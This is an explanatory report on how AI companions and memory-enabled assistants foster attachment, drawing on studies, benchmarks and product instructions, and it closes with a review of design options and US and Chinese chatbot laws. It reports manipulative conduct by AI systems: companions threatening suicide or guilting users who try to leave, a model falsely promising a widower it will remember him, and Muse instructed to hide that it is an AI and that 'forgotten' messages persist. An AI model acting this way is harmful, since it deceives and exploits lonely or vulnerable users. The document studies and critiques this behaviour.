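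The last column of the table shows why a company might keep the hint and drop the rest. Replies that claimed to need the user or to restrain them made people much more inclined to quit, but the hint did not. In Karpas's *When Users Say 'Goodbye' to AI* (2026), a podcast, De Freitas says that people are bad at detecting this tactic. His own data suggest they are a little better at it than that, since they rated the hint as more manipulative than a plain goodbye, though they didn't hold it against the app.

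### Sixteen romantic relationships

Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, studied how AI companions behave over months. They interviewed 16 people who, between the ages of 18 and 25, had been in a romantic relationship with an AI, 13 of whom also shared extracts from their chats. Participants described companions that pushed for more intimacy, asked for reassurance and followed almost every message with a question.

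Some of the companions' behaviour was alarming. When one woman tried to break up with a character on Character.AI, it threatened to kill itself. When another woman visited her human boyfriend, her companion sent notifications asking why she was with a person instead of it. A third woman's companion blocked her after arguments, and she used up her free messages winning it back and then had to pay for more.

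Six of the 16 had formed their relationships with general-purpose models: three with ChatGPT, one with Claude and Gemini, one with DeepSeek and one with Grok. One man told his ChatGPT companion he was tired of studying, and it asked whether he would stop talking to it once his life got better. The woman who used Claude and Gemini said her relationship began when the assistant wrote an essay on a topic they had been discussing and thanked "my human partner" at the end. When she asked what that meant, it asked whether she would be willing, and she said yes.

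Companion-like behaviour therefore doesn't require a companion app. But the researchers recruited only people who had been in such relationships, and users can instruct a general-purpose model to act romantically. These six cases show how the models can behave with willing users, but not how often they make romantic advances to someone who asks for an essay.

Memory mattered to some participants. One woman's companion would suddenly bring up a small detail she had mentioned days earlier, and she took this as a sign that he cared. A Replika user grew fonder of her companion as it learned more about her. But she also described an abrupt change after she asked it whether she would die alone with her cats. Its reply, which didn't require any stored information, reassured her and added "you have me". From then on, the companion seemed to her more like a person than a tool.

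### Do general-purpose assistants do the same?

De Freitas and colleagues deliberately left out assistants such as ChatGPT, and no other published study seems to have repeated their goodbye test on those assistants. Researchers at the Center for Democracy & Technology examined ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude alongside Replika and Character.AI. They listed 37 manipulative design patterns, according to 404 Media's *New Study Reveals the Manipulative Dark Patterns of AI Chatbots*. Such a list helps identify these patterns but doesn't measure how often they occur.

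Tests of the underlying models give some idea of how often assistants act like companions. *INTIMA* (Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite, 2025) tested four models, including Claude 4 and OpenAI's o3-mini, with 368 emotionally charged prompts. All four encouraged companionship much more often than they set boundaries.

Huang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) provide more recent figures in *EUDAIMONIA*. With input from psychologists, they wrote a code of conduct for chatbots. Among other things, it forbids claiming to have emotions, offering to replace human company, and using "engagement hooks", meaning anything beyond what the user asked for that prolongs a chat or encourages them to return. They then tested 26 models on 969 opening messages, mostly from casual conversation, and checked each reply against the rules that the message might lead a model to break.

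Grok-3, from early 2025, broke the rule in 67.3% of checks, the worst result. Grok-4.7, which xAI released 19 months later, had the best result at 13.8%. GPT-6 Astra broke the rule in 19.2% of checks and Claude Opus 5.5 in 28.6%. Across all the models, the rule against replacing human company was one of the two most often broken, at 63%.

Ordinary users would see far fewer violations than this. Huang and colleagues selected or rewrote the messages because they had already led some model to break a rule. The verdicts on engagement hooks were also sensitive to wording, and flipped in 14 of 36 comparisons when the researchers reworded a message without changing its meaning. The models were tested without a system prompt, so they lacked the memory and persona that a finished product adds.

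*CoMPASS* (Singh, Keavney and colleagues, 2026) examines how assistants respond as a user grows attached, which a single opening message can't show. Claude Sonnet 4 played four users, each of whom began with something ordinary, such as a homework question or a request for feedback on a short story. Over up to 12 exchanges, the simulated user then treated the assistant as a person, expressed a bond with it, handed decisions to it, or did all three. Claude Sonnet 4 was also the main judge, and scored every reply from 0 (setting a boundary) to 3 (actively encouraging the user).

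The average score over all conversations ranged from 0.14 for Claude Haiku 4.5 to 0.99 for an older, fast version of Grok. Claude Sonnet 4, the first judge, could have favoured other Claude models, but a second judge, GPT-5.2, ranked the eight models in almost the same order. However, GPT-5.2's highest score was only 2.4 times its lowest, compared with seven times for Claude Sonnet 4. Large and small models from the same company behaved alike, so Singh and colleagues concluded that the companies' training choices matter more than model size.

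Such behaviour can occur without persistent memory. In one reply, Gemini 3 Flash told a simulated widower that "you are never 'gone' from my perspective" and that he had become a permanent part of its understanding. Each conversation in the test was separate, so the model would have no record of him afterwards, despite its promise to remember him.

Grok does badly in CoMPASS and well in the other test because CoMPASS used models available in April 2026, before Grok-4.7. Its improvement suggests that a company can greatly reduce this behaviour within a couple of years, whatever it does about memory. Kirk and colleagues found that commercial models became warmer up to 2025, and the newer results suggest that some companies have since begun to restrain at least the riskier forms of that warmth.

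### What Meta tells Muse to do

Meta promotes Muse as a personal assistant for jobs such as grocery shopping and cancelling subscriptions, but some of its instructions would suit a companion app. Time's *Meta's Muse AI Agent Is Building a Dossier On You* (2026) analysed these instructions, which have Muse update pages every hour about the user and the people who appear in the user's chats, messages and emails, whether or not those people use Muse. The pages cover how people met, what they have in common, their disputes, and the "tensions and alliances" in the user's social group. Muse also reviews the day's conversations every night.

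A good human assistant would know some of this too. If a user asks for help planning a birthday dinner, it helps to know that two of the guests aren't speaking to each other. Other instructions concern the bond with the user. Meta tells Muse to "strengthen your relationship" by adapting how it talks and noticing inside jokes and shared context that make the relationship feel continuous.

Muse also infers goals that the user hasn't stated and keeps notes on which nudges work. One example in its instructions is "This user responds better to short nudges after 10 PM." Such a note could help someone who has asked for medication reminders, but it could equally help a product draw someone back into a chat late at night. Time reports Muse's instructions, not a sample of its messages to users, so we can't tell which use is more common. Muse agents also pass on lessons, such as when nudges are most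 persuasive, after removing names and other identifying details. Meta says it uses these lessons to improve the whole product.

The instructions also give Muse a persona, with the lines "You are not a chatbot" and "You are becoming someone." In voice mode, Muse must never call itself "AI" and must avoid mentioning that it lacks emotions or isn't human. Michal Luria, one of the researchers behind the list of 37 patterns, told Karpas that nearly all users know they are talking to an AI, but that knowing it doesn't change how they respond. If she is right, Meta's rule probably deceives few people, and dropping it might not weaken users' bond with Muse much.

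Meta didn't dispute Time's findings. A spokesperson said Muse remembers what matters to users, including what they choose to share about others, so that it can be a helpful assistant. Users decide how much access it gets and can tell it to forget things. According to Meta, the data doesn't go to its advertising system or to other people's agents.

Meta also lets users read the instructions and the notes about themselves in Muse's file browser, and export a copy. This makes Muse unusually easy to inspect for anyone who knows where to look, though Time doubts that most users do. Users' control over forgetting is incomplete, because the message in which they first shared something may stay in the chat after Muse has "forgotten" it. Meta instructs Muse not to point this out.

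### Mascots and names

Meta's Muse has a mascot called Jolly, a fuzzy, egg-shaped creature with rosy cheeks. OpenAI's dots come with optional characters that wear berets, bow ties or glasses, and users of both products can name their agent. Sataua (2026), in *A Clippy marketing moment with Muse*, asked both companies why they made these design choices. OpenAI said it wanted the characters to be approachable without getting in the way of work. It also said that names and looks help people tell several agents apart, and that the animations show when an agent is working. Meta didn't answer questions about Jolly's design.

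OpenAI's reasons are plausible for an office with five agents, but they don't explain details such as the beret. Justin Joseph, who teaches public relations at Boston University, told Sataua that people may assume a cute agent is safe and trustworthy, and treat it "less like software and more like a companion or assistant". That would matter for a product that requests access to email and payments. Ed Zitron, who runs a public relations firm and often criticises the industry, called the mascots "entirely marketing", designed to get the companies into the news.

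A user can like the character without trusting the agent more. In Engadget's *Don't let the adorable AI agents fool you*, the writer named their Muse "boo" and gave it a cat avatar, which puts on headphones and types on a tiny laptop when it has a task. The writer admitted that this brought a little joy, but had still connected only two non-Meta accounts, one for restaurant bookings and one for music.

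An assistant can also be cute without needing its user's care. Karpas compares AI companions to the Tamagotchi, an egg-shaped toy from 1996 with a digital creature that died if its owner didn't look after it. People became very attached to theirs, although the toy stored no information about them. Jolly looks a little like a Tamagotchi, but it doesn't die if a user ignores Muse for a week. The user just returns to a list of unfinished errands.

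### What memory brings with it

Companies can add or remove most of the features in the comparison without changing a product's memory. The companion apps pressed strangers to stay, Gemini claimed a lasting bond within a single chat, and a Tamagotchi could upset its owner without remembering them. An assistant can also have memory without these features. It can store a list of medications and last year's tax figures, go by the product's name, and answer "goodbye" with "goodbye". The woman with the complicated pension could use such an assistant for years without it ever claiming to care about her.

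A few features of companion apps depend on memory. Without it, an assistant can't refer to an old joke, ask how Tuesday's interview went, or learn that a particular person answers messages after ten at night. Memory also makes an assistant harder to leave, whatever its character.

Memory may matter most when combined with the other features. An app that knows nothing about a user has to rely on general curiosity, with a line such as "one more thing", while an app that remembers could mention the user's sister, who was waiting for test results. De Freitas and colleagues gave everyone in a group the same sentence, so their experiments didn't measure how much stronger a personal version would be. Remembered details can also make a claim of affection more believable, as they did for the woman whose companion recalled small things she had mentioned.

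By this comparison, ChatGPT with memory, used for letters and recipes, shares little with Replika beyond the stored information and the company's interest in return visits. Muse is closer, because Meta has combined an extensive memory with a character, an instruction to strengthen the relationship and notes on what persuades each user. Time doesn't report that Muse begs users to stay or claims to suffer without them, the behaviours that most clearly distinguish companion apps. Muse could also still order the groceries and remember who is allergic to nuts if Meta removed the instructions about the relationship.

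## Which designs and laws could keep memory useful and still let a conversation end?

A company or a legislature can change an assistant's memory, its unrequested messages or the way it ends its replies. Some changes help a session end, some make the next session less likely to start, and some keep an old subject from returning after the user has moved on. A break reminder, for example, can end a long evening of chat but doesn't stop the assistant from texting the next morning.

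### Keeping memory out of a chat

The simplest design is a chat without memory. The assistant can't bring up an old subject, but the user has to explain the background again each time, which makes coming back harder.

Turning memory off probably does little to reduce people's attachment to an assistant. Privacy and honesty are better reasons to turn it off. A promise to forget can make an early private conversation more comfortable, and several models flattered users less without a memory profile.

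A temporary chat also requires the user to decide in advance. Someone who opens an ordinary chat for help with a letter and ends up writing about her late husband couldn't have known she would want the assistant to forget it. A product could offer the choice at the end of the chat instead.

If memory is limited to one project, the user can delete the folder when the task is over, which gives the product a clear sign that the matter is closed. The user has to do some filing and repeat facts that matter everywhere, such as an allergy. Project memory would prevent mistakes like one in *Before Bringing It Up* (Guo, He and Quan, 2026), where an assistant put details of a user's own studies into material about somebody else. But no published trial seems to have tested whether people with project memory return less often or finish more tasks.

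### Notes that expire and notes users can edit

An expiry date removes a note unless something renews it. Guo and colleagues interviewed users of AI companions and general-purpose assistants, and one complained that her companion still brought up a cold from weeks earlier. Another would rather the AI didn't store a passing mood at all, but said "if it has to be remembered, one week is enough."

Expiry deletes a note altogether, whereas some retrieval systems only let it fade. It works best when the product sets the date by the type of fact. A note about a mood might last a week and one about a job search three months, while an allergy should stay until the user removes it. Expiry disadvantages people who need the assistant to notice slow changes, such as months of bad sleep.

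Deleting memories by age also doesn't account for facts that change. One interviewee was writing a story in which two years had passed and a character's grades had improved, but the AI went back to treating the character as a poor student. The system should have replaced the old note with a new one, regardless of the old note's age.

Visible, editable memory lets users make such corrections themselves. Three of the eight people in the main round of interviews talked about inspecting, correcting or deleting what the AI had stored. But many users may not bother, since most of the ChatGPT users in Dash and colleagues' study had never asked for a change to their saved notes. Users also still have to find the errors, and editing doesn't affect how often the assistant raises a correct note at a bad moment.

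Another interviewee wanted the AI to ask before using what it remembered. Asking lets the user say no at a bad moment, but it interrupts the conversation, and the question can itself bring up the painful subject. Guo and colleagues suggest that an assistant should ask only when permission is unclear, and that the question should be easy to decline and not reveal the stored detail.

### Treating the end of a chat as an instruction

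Guo and colleagues argue that chat products should treat a user's attempt to close, redirect or restart a conversation as evidence of how far the assistant should reuse its contents. Products have little reason to do this now, because a finished chat and an abandoned one look the same in a log. One person the researchers interviewed had deliberately opened a new conversation for a new task, and objected when the AI brought an earlier personal problem into it. Another kept trying to steer her AI companion away from a painful experience, but the companion kept returning to it.

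An assistant could use the way a user ends a topic to decide what to bring up later, which most products don't do. If a user says "That's sorted, thanks" about a broken boiler, the assistant could record the repair as finished and not ask about it again. If she mentions her sister and then changes the subject, it could leave the sister out of later chats unless the user brings her up.

Guo and colleagues turned the interviews into a written procedure called Reconsider, which goes into the prompt with the stored history. For each remembered item, the model has to make five checks:

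1. The item is still correct and concerns the right person.
2. The user has not closed the subject or asked the assistant to check first.
3. The reply would be worse without it.
4. There is a reason to use it now.
5. The item supports the conclusion the model wants to draw. One bad night doesn't make someone an anxious person.

The model leaves a remembered item out of its reply, uses it without mentioning it, mentions it, or asks permission. A request not to mention something also rules out hints.

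The researchers tested Reconsider on 80 invented situations with five models and compared each reply with one written under brief, ordinary instructions. In one situation, a user who had slept badly before an exam wanted to celebrate getting through it. The ordinary reply suggested putting aside the sleeplessness and the fear of failing, which reminded the user of both. With Reconsider, the model mentioned only "recent tension" and suggested a meal or a film.

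Two other models judged the pairs. GPT-6 Pro chose Reconsider in 36.5% of pairs, the ordinary reply in 21.3%, and neither in the rest. Claude Fable 5.1 chose Reconsider in 50.8% and the ordinary reply in 28.0%. The gains were clearest for DeepSeek and Gemini, and the results for the GPT and Claude models were inconclusive.

Part of the gain may come from Reconsider's general advice on conversation rather than its instructions about memory. When the researchers removed only the memory instructions and retested two models, the full version led by just 5.6 and 7.5 percentage points, too little to be sure of a difference. No users judged the replies. Reconsider can also make a model too cautious. When a user who was sleeping badly referred to "that thing", the model with Reconsider didn't name either of the two worries in its memory, and both judges preferred the reply that did.

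People also disagree about what an assistant should remember. Zheng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Customizing Emotional Support*, had 22 people with moderate to high social loneliness build their own supportive chatbots and use them for seven to ten days. Six wanted to remove conversations with negative content so that the chatbot wouldn't bring them up again, while six others wanted it to keep a full record. One of the latter said the record should include hard times because real relationships can't consist "solely of positivity".

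One participant who wanted to remove conversations suggested a compromise that would let users block a memory for a time and reactivate it later. This would suit someone who can't bear to discuss a bereavement in March but wants to in September, when an expiry date would already have deleted the conversation. The study was small and asked people to imagine features rather than use them, but the 12 who took a side split evenly, which suggests that no single default will please everyone.

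### Reminders, last lines and unrequested messages

A break reminder interrupts a session after a set time. It takes a few seconds of the user's time, and can break their concentration if it arrives while they are working on difficult code. It doesn't reach people who use an assistant briefly and often. Most sessions in Quan and colleagues' study ended within minutes, so a reminder after an hour would rarely have appeared.

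A timed reminder is crude but reliable. One tied to the task would come closer to a natural ending, but the software would have to detect when the task was done, which even human annotators found hard.

An assistant can also stop when it has answered, adding a next step only if the user needs it to finish what they came for. Users would miss an occasional good idea that they wouldn't have thought to request. The goodbye experiments with "Jessie" give some support for this design, but the replies in them came after the user had tried to leave, and an offer of help at the end of a tax answer is much milder.

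Turning off unrequested messages affects return visits more directly than the other designs do. An assistant that never writes first can remember everything about a job search and still wait for the user to mention it. What users lose depends on what counts as a request. If someone asks for an alert when registration opens, the message is part of the task. Users lose little without texts that the company considers "relevant for you", unless the assistant notices something important, such as a cancelled flight. One of Guo and colleagues' interviewees used a companion app every day with its unprompted messages disabled, so at least for her the habit didn't depend on them. A company could measure the effect on other people by switching these messages off for a random group of users.

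### A cap on memory in emotional conversations

Shi and colleagues want regulators to cap cross-session memory in emotionally supportive conversations. They expect such memory to build familiarity and speed up attachment.

The two randomised trials of memory don't show this, even though Akbulut's participants had the kind of conversation the cap would cover. But the trials were short and could have missed a modest effect. Kirk's trial gives stronger grounds for restraining warmth than for restraining memory.

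A cap would also be hard to apply. If, as Shi and colleagues argue, support often begins in the middle of a task, the software has to detect when a letter about a pension has become a conversation about grief. They separately propose that an assistant notify users when it detects this shift. If the software is wrong, a notification only adds a line to read, whereas a cap could make the assistant forget a deadline because the user sounded upset when she mentioned it.

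Even a correct cap on memory has drawbacks. A widow would have to tell the assistant again that her husband has died, and someone who described suicidal thoughts on Monday might return on Tuesday to an assistant that had no record of it. A safety exception would deal with the second case.

The proposal doesn't specify whether the cap would limit the length of the notes or their content. A cap on length would probably make little difference to users, since the AI diary's users were about as satisfied with a short summary as with a complete record. But a short summary can still include a husband's name, the date of the funeral and the fact that the user can't sleep, and those details may be enough to make an assistant seem like a confidant. A cap on content that kept feelings out of the notes but allowed practical facts would be a better test of Shi and colleagues' idea, and it wouldn't interfere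 with the pension work.

Their other proposals depend less on memory being the cause. They want companies to exclude emotional conversations from the engagement metrics that guide product decisions, and to occasionally encourage users to tell a friend, a relative or a professional what they have told the AI. They also want independent audits of whether people who use AI heavily for support have less human contact. Excluding emotional conversations would again require software to recognise them, but its errors would distort a company's statistics rather than a user's records.

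### What companies ask of their models

Anthropic and OpenAI both address reliance in the documents they publish on how their models should behave. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution for Claude accepts reliance that a person would endorse on reflection. For example, someone who asks for a piece of code may not want to learn to write it. The constitution also compares the right kind of engagement to that of a trusted person who cares about us, whom we return to because they do us good and not because we feel compelled to. OpenAI's Model Spec, as revised in October 2025, puts more emphasis on other people. It says the assistant should support users' connections to the world around them and avoid encouraging isolation or emotional reliance on itself.

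Anthropic's test works well for the woman with the pension, because she would surely endorse not having to explain her case again. It is harder to apply to someone like Abbey, who valued her ChatGPT companion but was also working with a therapist to spend less time with it. OpenAI's principle is easier to check from a transcript, since a reader can see whether a reply discouraged someone from calling a friend. But it is less useful for a person who returns thirty times a day for small tasks and never mentions their feelings.

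Both documents mainly concern what a model writes. The people who build the product decide how long to store chats, whether to turn memory on by default, and whether to send notifications in the evening. A model could follow everything the documents say about reliance and still be part of an app designed to bring people back.

### Four American laws

In 2025, California and New York each passed a law on companion chatbots, SB 243 in California and Article 47 in New York. In the autumn of 2026, both states passed a second law with stricter rules for children, Adam's Law in California and Article 48 in New York.

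| Law | In force | Memory | Time and messages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Article 47, New York | 5 November 2025 | Part of the definition of a companion | Notice at the start, and at least every three hours, that the user isn't talking to a human |
| SB 243, California | 1 January 2026 | No direct limit | For users known to be under 18, a break reminder at least every three hours |
| Adam's Law, California | 1 January 2027, with most duties from 1 July | Off by default for under-18s, with exceptions from age 16 | By default, no push notifications, one hour per session and two hours a day |
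| Article 48, New York | 1 January 2027 | No use of personal information from earlier sessions, for under-18s and anyone whose age the company hasn't checked | No unprompted questions about the user's feelings |

Whether these laws apply to ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini depends on how each one defines a companion.

### Is an assistant with memory a companion?

SB 243, the California Legislature's *Companion chatbots* (2025), covers AI systems that give human-like replies and are "capable of meeting a user's social needs". The definition mentions human-like features and the ability to "sustain a relationship across multiple interactions". It depends on what a system can do, so it may cover ChatGPT, which can comfort someone who is lonely. Memory strengthens the case for including ChatGPT, because an assistant that recalls last week's quarrel is better able to sustain a relationship. But the law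 doesn't mention stored information, as the Future of Privacy Forum's *Understanding the New Wave of Chatbot Legislation* points out, so turning memory off might not exempt a product.

The main exemption is for bots that companies offer "only" for purposes such as customer service, productivity or technical assistance. An assistant that will also discuss personal matters, such as a divorce, doesn't fit that description. The law firm Bass, Berry & Sims reads the law similarly, concluding that a chatbot's purpose doesn't determine whether the law covers it unless an exemption applies.

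SB 243 also exempts stand-alone voice assistants that neither sustain a relationship across interactions nor tend to provoke an emotional response. A kitchen speaker that only sets timers is exempt, but it could lose the exemption if its maker adds memory and a personality.

New York's Article 47 is narrower. The New York State Senate's *Definitions* (2025) defines a companion as a system designed to simulate a sustained human-like relationship by retaining information from earlier sessions to personalise the exchange, asking unprompted emotion-based questions, and keeping up a dialogue about personal matters. The definition joins these criteria with "and", so memory alone isn't enough. The article also exempts systems "primarily designed and marketed" for efficiency, research or technical help.

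ChatGPT with memory, used for letters and recipes, would probably fall outside the definition. A product like Muse is harder to classify. Meta sells it for errands, which favours the exemption, but instructs it to strengthen its relationship with the user. If it texted on the evening of a job interview to ask whether the user was nervous, it would be asking an unprompted question about emotions based on stored information. A law firm's summary, Mondaq's *New York's Safeguards for AI Companions Are Now in Effect*, reads the definition as including chatbots that act as companions as well as those designed to be.

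When New York Governor Kathy Hochul signed Article 47 into law in May 2025, her office's *Governor Hochul Signs Legislation Expanding Historic Empire AI Consortium* linked memory to retention by describing companions as systems that remember personal details and are "designed to keep users engaged". The remedy was mild, however, because most people already know what the required notice says, that they aren't talking to a human, and the notice includes no suggestion to stop.

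### California's limits for children

Adam's Law is named after Adam Raine, a Californian teenager who died by suicide in 2025 after conversations with ChatGPT. His parents are suing OpenAI. The Los Angeles Times' *Newsom signs bills that aim to make social media, AI chatbots safer* (2026) reports that the company publicly supported the bill. The law keeps SB 243's definition of a companion, so the same argument about scope applies, but its name and OpenAI's support suggest that both sides expect it to cover ChatGPT.

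The act, which GovBuddy's *SB 1119* (2026) reproduces, combines several of the designs above. For users under 18, memory and push notifications are off, sessions can last up to an hour, and daily use can total up to two hours. Only a parent with a linked account can change these settings. For users aged 16 and 17, a company may turn memory on by default if it has effective controls, such as ones that stop the assistant from using memory to extend earlier conversations on risky topics. It may also keep old chats for these users to reopen if it doesn't build a lasting profile from those chats.

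The limit on memory doesn't apply to information that the assistant needs to keep a child safe or to follow the user's preferences, so an assistant could remember a 14-year-old's nut allergy. Companies must also take reasonable measures to stop an assistant from discouraging breaks, suggesting that a child needs to return often, or claiming a special understanding of the child.

An earlier draft would have required companies to delete a child's chats within 48 hours unless a parent agreed to memory, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's July analysis, *SB 1119* (2026). The final act limits what the assistant can use in later chats but doesn't require that deletion. It is stricter on notifications, which the draft would have banned only at certain hours.

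The daily limit applies to each company's chatbots separately, so a child who reaches it with one company can switch to another's chatbot. The act also removes SB 243's three-hour break reminder. According to National Law Review's *California Enacts Companion Chatbot Child Safety Requirements*, the act takes effect in January 2027, but most of the new duties start that July. Californian children may therefore have neither the old reminder nor the new limits for six months.

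The children's protections can also affect adults, because a company must either determine users' ages by a specified method or give everyone those protections. If it gives them to everyone, it can change the default settings only for someone it actually knows to be an adult.

### New York's twelve-hour rule

Article 48, in the New York State Senate's *S. 9051--B* (2026), has the broadest scope. It covers any generative AI system with a natural-language interface that gives "ongoing, adaptive responses", and it doesn't require a relationship with the user. Systems for research or technical help are exempt only if they can't respond on other topics. General-purpose assistants are therefore clearly covered, and Geo News' *New York passes law restricting children's use of AI chatbots* (2026) names ChatGPT as an example.

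Article 47 includes memory in its definition of a companion, and Article 48 restricts memory directly. For a user under 18, the system can't use information about health, well-being or "matters personal to the user" that it acquired more than twelve hours earlier or in a previous session. The act doesn't define a session, but the twelve-hour limit prevents a company from avoiding the rule by treating a month-long thread as a single session.

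As written, this could stop an assistant from doing useful things. A 16-year-old who mentioned a nut allergy last week would have to mention it again before asking for a recipe, because an allergy is information about physical health and the article has no safety exception like California's. A teenager who talked about self-harm yesterday would also have to bring it up again before the assistant could take it into account. It is unclear whether a record of last week's algebra mistakes counts as a personal matter. Justine Gluck of the Future of Privacy Forum told the Associated Press that several of the act's categories are broad or undefined, according to Boston 25 News' *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids*. The industry group Tech:NYC has also criticised the act's "vague language". The state's attorney general can issue rules that might settle such cases.

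At the signing, Governor Hochul said that chatbots would no longer be able to "keep" sensitive information about minors' health. But the provision on memory bars only using the information, so a company could store it and still comply with that provision as long as the assistant never drew on it.

The restrictions also apply to adults until the company has checked their age, and users can't pass the check just by saying they are over 18. In New York, the woman with the complicated pension may therefore have to prove her age before her assistant can use what she told it last month. After that, the article doesn't limit what the assistant remembers about her.

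### China's draft rules

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China, published draft rules on human-like AI services in December 2025. They applied to services that imitate human personality and interact with users emotionally, a description that doesn't mention memory. The draft required these services to remind both adults and children to pause after two hours of continuous use.

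It also required a service offering emotional companionship to provide an easy way to exit, to stop promptly when a user asked to leave by pressing a button or typing a keyword, and not to obstruct the exit. A companion that answered "I think I'll log off now" with "one more thing" would probably break that rule, regardless of how long the user had been talking to it.
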